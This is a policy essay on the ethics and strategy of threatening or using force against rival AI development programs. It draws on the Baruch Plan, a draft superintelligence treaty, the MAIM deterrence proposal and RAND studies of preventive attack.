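The United States tried to remove the veto on atomic energy matters in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. He wanted swift and certain punishment for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence (speech in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

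A permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked such a punishment, so Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Much like today's advocates of strikes on AI programs, he thought there would be too little time for debate, because a country that seized an atomic plant on its territory might build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He dismissed talk of "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolationism.

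But the United States would give up its own bombs only after the inspections and punishments were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946) reported in a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow. Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) gives the Russian view that he did so because the plan replaced the veto with majority voting and the United States had the majority.

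Fairer terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Commission still recommended a treaty that December, which would deny wilful violators the protection of a veto, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes. Its text also forbade any government to use a veto to obstruct inspections, according to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never adopted.

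Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat at the time, later wrote that Moscow could only have understood the demand for punishment as a threat of war. Punishing a great power means fighting it, whatever the voting rules are. Abolishing the veto would have made that war lawful, but no less destructive.

The order of the steps also matters for AI. If the United States demanded inspections of Chinese data centers while its own companies kept training, it would be repeating Baruch's offer. Both countries would have to stop training at about the same time, so they would need to agree on how to check each other before either had much reason to trust the other.

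### Countries outside the treaty

In Scher and colleagues' version of the superintelligence treaty, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Any surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The Council would also review attacks under *Article XII*. If it did so by consensus too, either country could block a finding that it had attacked wrongly. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website at least has the Council report to a conference of all the parties. An impartial panel like Buchanan and Keohane's, without members from the attacking or targeted state, would be much better.

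The drafters hope members will wait for a ruling before attacking, so they set short deadlines. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires.

Buchanan and Keohane later doubted their proposed coalition of democracies, which China and Russia would see as a hostile alliance. They looked instead to states that consent in advance to intervention on their own territory. Such consent carries serious risks. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to preserve Cyprus's constitutional settlement. Turkey cited the treaty to justify invading in 1974, and its troops are still there.

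Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. If the members of a treaty promised not to treat a strike as aggression, their promise would not bind a non-member they bombed. The members also could not use the treaty to override the UN Charter, which prevails over any conflicting treaty.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. The Security Council condemned India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 and urged both countries to stop, but it did not authorise force, and other states gained no right to bomb their laboratories. Scher and colleagues defend *Article XII* by citing sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran, and the inspections and bombing of Iraq in the 1990s. Unlike India, Israel and Pakistan, Iran and Iraq belonged to the treaty, and Iraq was also under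 direct orders from the Council.

Yudkowsky's TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calls for readiness to strike even states outside an international agreement. He later defended such force as predictable and avoidable, but conceded that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of the harvest. A clear warning therefore doesn't give anyone the right to impose a rule, even if it makes the rule easier to obey.

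The moral case for force is stronger if nearly every country has joined the ban. A state has a duty not to endanger everyone else whether or not it signed, just as a robber has a duty not to rob whether or not he voted for the law. If 190 governments had examined the danger and given up the technology themselves, a state outside the ban could hardly call it one rival's excuse for holding it back. That state's program would also be more dangerous than the same program today, because it might be the only one left.

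The number of governments that sign a treaty would be good evidence that superintelligence is dangerous only if they signed freely. Scher and colleagues propose attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI for permitted uses, and putting economic pressure on some that still refuse. A small country that joins to escape sanctions provides little evidence of the danger. A state outside the treaty should also have had the chance to join on the same terms as everyone else, including a share of the benefits and some influence over the rules. The United States and China might not offer those terms if they ran the treaty.

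Britain faced a similar problem with the slave trade, which it banned for its own subjects in 1807. Ten years later a British court ordered the release of *Le Louis*, a French slave ship that the navy had seized, because no treaty let Britain search French ships in peacetime. The judge, William Scott, condemned attempts "to procure an eminent good by means that are unlawful". Britain then spent decades negotiating treaties that allowed such searches. In 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil largely ended the trade within a few years.

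Few people now regret that result. But Brazil had promised by treaty to end the trade, Britain had already given up its own, and slave ships were plainly harming people. A country that had not joined an AI ban would have made no such promise, and the harm from its AI program would still be a prediction.

A near-universal ban on building superintelligence might in time become customary law and bind even states that never joined it, except perhaps those that had objected from the start. A bound state that built superintelligence anyway would be breaching a legal duty, but states often breach legal duties, and a breach alone does not give others a right to use force against them.

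If the United States and China agreed on a ban and persuaded Britain, France and Russia to support it, the Security Council could make it binding on every UN member and, if necessary, authorise force against a country that defied it. In Yudkowsky's North Korean example, the two powers would then have little need for *Article XII*. They would need it mainly if the Council had no time to vote, or if the country refusing the ban was a permanent member or was protected by one. In Yudkowsky's earlier example, that country was Russia. The allies would have neither Russia's consent nor the Council's approval, and they would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

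## Would threatening force prevent a catastrophe or bring on a war?

Yudkowsky, *Article XII* and the MAIM proposal all favour threatening an attack over carrying one out. If a threat made governments stop dangerous work, nobody would have to bomb anything, and many of the objections to preventive force would matter less. But a government that makes such a threat may have to act on it, and the threat itself could push a rival towards war.

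### May a state threaten what it may not do?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so a threat to bomb a data center is illegal whenever the bombing would be, even if the government making the threat hopes never to carry it out.

Philosophers have found the moral question harder, mostly because of nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to kill tens of millions of the other's civilians, though hardly anyone thought it could be right to carry out the threat. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars. Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the babies would suffer from being tied there, while people who live under a nuclear threat go about their ordinary lives. He still thought the threat immoral, and accepted it only as a response to a permanent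 emergency and only while states kept looking for an alternative.

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. He imagined a case in which only a sincere intention to retaliate against innocent people would prevent a vast and unjust attack. Forming that intention would probably save millions of lives, even though carrying it out would kill innocent people for no purpose. Kavka concluded that the principle fails when someone forms an intention purely to prevent the situation in which they would act on it. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez disagreed in a 1987 book, arguing that anyone who sincerely intends to kill the innocent has already made a murderous choice, whatever good comes of it.

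A threat to disable machines avoids much of this problem. It is aimed at the dangerous program, so it doesn't hold a population hostage. If the rival ignores the threat, sabotage can still stop the training run, whereas nuclear retaliation cannot save cities already destroyed. If the sabotage would be justified, a government can sincerely threaten it without intending anything wrong.

If the attack would not be justified, Kavka's problem returns, and his answer would sometimes still permit the threat. On the starting figures in the earlier example, an air strike would cause 10 million more expected deaths than it prevented, but persuading the rival to stop its program by threat alone would prevent 80 million. The threat would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it worked more than one time in nine, even if the government attacked every time it failed. This assumes that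 the threat does not itself make a war or an accident more likely.

The threat may also extend from machines to people. MAIM's escalation ladder ends in wider hostilities, and a state that relied on that prospect would be holding populations hostage, as nuclear deterrence did. Leaders would also be more willing to carry out a threat to wreck computers than one to destroy a city. A government that expected to sabotage its rival every few months could not claim, as Walzer could for nuclear states, that it threatened evil in order not to do it.

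### Drawing a line and seeing it crossed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM does badly on most of them. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, the rival must know where that line is, and others must be able to see when it is crossed. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must be responsive to the prospect of harm.

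Hendrycks has proposed a red line at an "intelligence recursion", his term for fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. The systems that would do this research also write ordinary software, so a company could be very close to the line before it had done anything forbidden. It could also cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The line could be drawn earlier, at the abilities that make such research possible, but a model that improves at programming usually improves at AI research too, and even its developers cannot predict by how much.

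Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how severe the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. Similarly, Delaney argues that Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its drones, and is probably more careful as a result. Governments could keep discussing what alarms them, and if talking failed, early acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

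These examples work because the forbidden act is exceptional. A foreign hacker can easily avoid it by leaving the grid alone, but an AI company gets closer to it by doing its normal work. A judge hears both sides before deciding what is "reasonable", whereas under MAIM the frightened state decides alone. Sabotage also works poorly as a message if the victim doesn't recognise it, and the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder include sabotage that looks like an accident.

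Even if the line were clear, it would be hard to tell whether a rival had crossed it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where radar and satellites can detect incoming missiles and usually show who fired them. An AI project might be spread over many sites or hidden underground. A spy who learned everything about how a system was trained might still not know what it could do in a war.

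MAIM's proponents hope that states can use threats to obtain inspections, which would solve this problem. MIRI finds the plan circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat that was supposed to obtain them. The state could avoid this by threatening consequences unrelated to AI, but that would be an unprecedented kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility is a problem with racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They add that states will be slow to open their data centers to inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. They are right that rivals would misjudge each other even without MAIM, but the consequences of a misjudgment depend on policy. A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has to decide what to do about an ambiguous one, whereas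 without that promise it could keep watching.

### Would the threat be believed?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM within two weeks of its publication. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to prevent it. They expect each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" because nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, and they call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

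They also doubt that a believable threat would change much. A state that gives in loses its program, and a state that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. Let *p* be the chance that the sabotage works, *V* the value the state places on winning the race, and *C* the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily. The state gains by carrying on if:

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *C*

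If *C* is close to zero, the state does better to carry on unless the sabotage is certain to succeed. To deter the state, *C* must be more than a ninth of *V* if *p* is 90%, more than *V* if *p* is 50%, and more than nine times *V* if *p* is 10%. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, describes *V* as the power to dominate every rival. A cautious government might still stop, because it could fear losing more than it valued winning.

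MIRI expects *p* to be low. Developers who notice a problem can go back to an earlier copy of the model, and operators can switch off machines before malicious software reaches all of them. In the essay's war games, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. Its author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even air strikes, stopped AI development, though the sample was small. If sabotage only delays a program, a state has to raise *C* instead by threatening things other than the program. This is deterrence by punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

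Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident about sabotage. They argue that the largest data centers are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, that most AI companies have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A rival that hardened its data centers against attack would have less money for research. If states reserved their threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, developers would have a reason to choose safer ones.

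That last argument is a good one because a developer who can switch methods gives up only the risky method's advantage over the safe one. This makes *V* in the formula smaller, so a modest threat may be enough. The argument is weaker if leaders think an intelligence recursion is the only way to win.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a state able to carry out sabotage can be deterred from it. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American position as evidence that vague threats work. But if fear of an American response has protected the power grid, it should also protect American data centers, so China's threat to sabotage them is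 not very credible.

A leading state could not rely on retaliating in kind, however. In a footnote to his chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller remarks that a state losing the race might happily sacrifice its own AI program to destroy its opponent's more valuable one. China would lose less than the United States if both countries' programs were destroyed. To deter it, the United States would therefore have to threaten China with something worse than the loss of its data centers, and a small act of sabotage could lead to a much larger conflict.

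Leaders might also hesitate because training an AI model is normal behaviour and attacking a data center is not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will adapt. This matters here too, because deterrence works better if the target also accepts that sabotage is self-defence. A president who thinks China is defending itself can slow down without disgrace, but Wildeford and Delaney warn that this will be very hard if voters think China is blackmailing them. Delaney suggests that the president could instead say the country is slowing down because of its own worries about safety.

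Delaney also estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM proves correct as a prediction. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, an outcome that could include a major war.

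### Is it safe to comply?

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. MIRI's list of conditions omits this condition, which may be the hardest for MAIM to meet.

If the United States agreed not to automate its AI research, it would want assurances that China would leave its remaining data centers alone and would not use the pause to overtake it. Hendrycks and Khoja make the first assurance harder to believe. In answer to critics who doubt that governments will take AI seriously enough, they say that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. That is probably true, but it means an American president would expect Chinese hackers to be at work whatever the United States did. In the war games, too,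 sabotage was constant whether or not a state had crossed a line, and a state that will be sabotaged anyway has little reason to restrain its AI program.

Delaney is fairly hopeful about the second assurance. He thinks the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Both countries would need a way to check that such limits were being kept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores whether mechanisms built into AI chips could provide one. States might use them to guarantee that their AI work would not upset the balance of power, or more modestly, that it would not undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. The more modest guarantee might satisfy a government that fears domination, but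 it would do little to reassure one that fears an accident.

### What would make a preventive attack likely?

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. If so, threats could hardly make matters worse, and agreed rules for sabotage might make them better. But in a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They identify four variables that affect whether a state will launch a preventive attack, apply them to AGI and work through three scenarios.

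The first variable is how much the balance of power is expected to shift. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that this depends on how fast AGI spreads. If companies and armed forces take years to put it to use, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. If AI rapidly improves itself and transforms armies within months, that state may expect to be weak forever.

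In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon doubts that even an enormous lead would matter as much as people fear. He thinks AGI could not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys and other delivery methods. A country with nuclear weapons could therefore still refuse demands. Delaney agrees that dozens of warheads would probably survive. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, which would make the shift in power far more frightening.

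Attackers also have to expect force to work. A strike looks more promising if progress towards AGI depends on a few enormous data centers than if developers can train models at many smaller sites. It looks even less promising if the rival can rebuild quickly or already has copies of its best models elsewhere.

The third variable is the harm a state risks by using force, which at worst is a general war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. It adds that they might still take the risk, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leaders will probably think covert sabotage much less risky than bombing. Mueller considers small attacks harder to deter than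 large ones for this reason, and warns that they can grow into wars.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as intolerable demands once the rival is stronger. That belief depends more on politics than on technology, and it can change, as it did between the United States and China within a decade of China's first nuclear test. Mueller finds it remarkable that many people who predict breathtaking changes in technology assume that hostility between the two countries will stay exactly as it is.

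An attack becomes likely only when leaders hold several beliefs at once. According to the RAND study, which Clark quotes, the odds are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. They would also have to believe that the rival is committed to their destruction and that they can stop it by force without starting a general war. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs, which helps explain why the overall probability is low. But these are beliefs about the future, and leaders can hold them even if they are false.

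Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense because leaders must rely on uncertain forecasts before AGI exists, but a state that has it will know what it can do and may have new weapons that make an attack easier. The finding is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the trailing state to restrain the leading one. The greater danger may come later, when the leading state attacks countries that are catching up but have little power left to deter it. Such an attack would also be the hardest kind to justify, because the leading state would be bombing other countries for trying to build what it already had. The United States would be doing this if it got AGI first and then attacked China to keep it from following, which Stokes's proposed exercise might lead officials to consider.

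### Riding it out

The RAND study proposes making attacks less worthwhile. If developers spread their work over several protected data centers with spare capacity, a rival would gain little by destroying one.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a policy on this idea. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering the new military capabilities that AI may give its rivals. The aim is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Their inspiration is the Cold War. The superpower rivalry became more stable largely because each side had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a surprise attack, so neither could gain much by striking first.

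Mazarr proposes a similar approach called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States would be open about its own intentions. It would also watch foreign programs closely, avoid falling far behind and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it would make first strikes a standing policy, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to carry one out successfully. His case assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and he concedes that a single dramatic breakthrough could change everyone's calculations.

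These policies and MAIM conflict over whether states should harden their data centers. Under MAIM, data centers should remain exposed to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival which hardens them while refusing transparency and negotiation confirms its belligerent intentions. Under AGI Rideout, hardening is an ordinary precaution. If one government followed MAIM and another followed AGI Rideout, the first could mistake the second's fortifications for preparations to dominate the world. They would need to tell each other what the fortifications were for, and probably let inspectors inside.

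If the main danger is that one state will gain a monopoly, AGI Rideout seems the better policy. It gives frightened governments another way to protect themselves, and it does less harm than MAIM if their fears are exaggerated. But it does much less about loss of control. Resilient data centers would be harder for outsiders to shut down in an emergency, and a policy that doesn't try to slow the race leaves developers just as likely to build something they cannot control.

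MIRI would instead move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other states could see these far more easily than automated research and would have time to respond, but everyone would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. No government would accept such a line for itself while others ignored it, so this version of deterrence could work only alongside an agreement much like the draft treaty.

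### When a belief brings on the war

Suppose American officials become convinced that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, and say so in public. Chinese leaders who were content to stay a few months behind now have to consider that finishing second may mean being ruled by the United States. They speed up, hide their data centers and prepare to disable American ones. American officials discover this, take it as proof that China wants to dominate, and plan attacks of their own. The two countries could go to war even if superintelligence would never have given anyone the power to rule the world.

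*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for the United States trying to win the race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, the race is extremely dangerous, because rivals who share them have good reason to fight before it ends.

The argument also counts against promoting MAIM. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not, for now, expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage, and that they see a gradual competition in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then use it better. If so, Chinese leaders have little reason to threaten American data centers, and MAIM does not yet describe the world. According to TIME's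 version of the proposal, MAIM is expected to become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility". Delaney lists raising China's concern about the race as a step that a supporter of MAIM might take. That would partly mean convincing China that an American lead could be decisive, a belief that the RAND study associates with attack.

MAIM's defenders can reply that Chinese analysts already understand the stakes, and that a sound policy cannot depend on a rival's ignorance. Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, in which keeping leaders in the dark seems crazy but informing them may make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control.

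Advocates of force don't need to keep quiet to reduce this danger, but they should say which AI threat they mean. A leader who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence has no reason to try to win the race, and has as much reason to stop the program at home as the one abroad. That belief can still lead to an air strike, as Yudkowsky's essays show, but it leaves room for a deal in which everyone stops. A leader who believes that superintelligence would be obedient and all-powerful has reason to hurry and to fear anyone else who does. Advocates who invoke both fears to make their case sound stronger spread this second, more dangerous belief along with the first.

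They should also be candid about how uncertain the military advantage is. Mueller advises a country that is ahead, and whose rival is nervous, to avoid "overselling" what AGI could do in war or coercion. He admits that the US government has little influence over expectations compared with the companies, which attract investment by promising that AI will change everything.

Public threats reach foreign governments as well as voters. Hu Xijin's talk of missiles was a reply to Stokes's proposal for an exercise. Officials could have run that exercise privately and learned just as much. A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but the rival also needs to know what it must stop doing, how it can prove that it has stopped, and what the threatening country will give up in return. If an advocate publishes only the threat, the rival has a reason to prepare for war without being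 shown how to avoid it.
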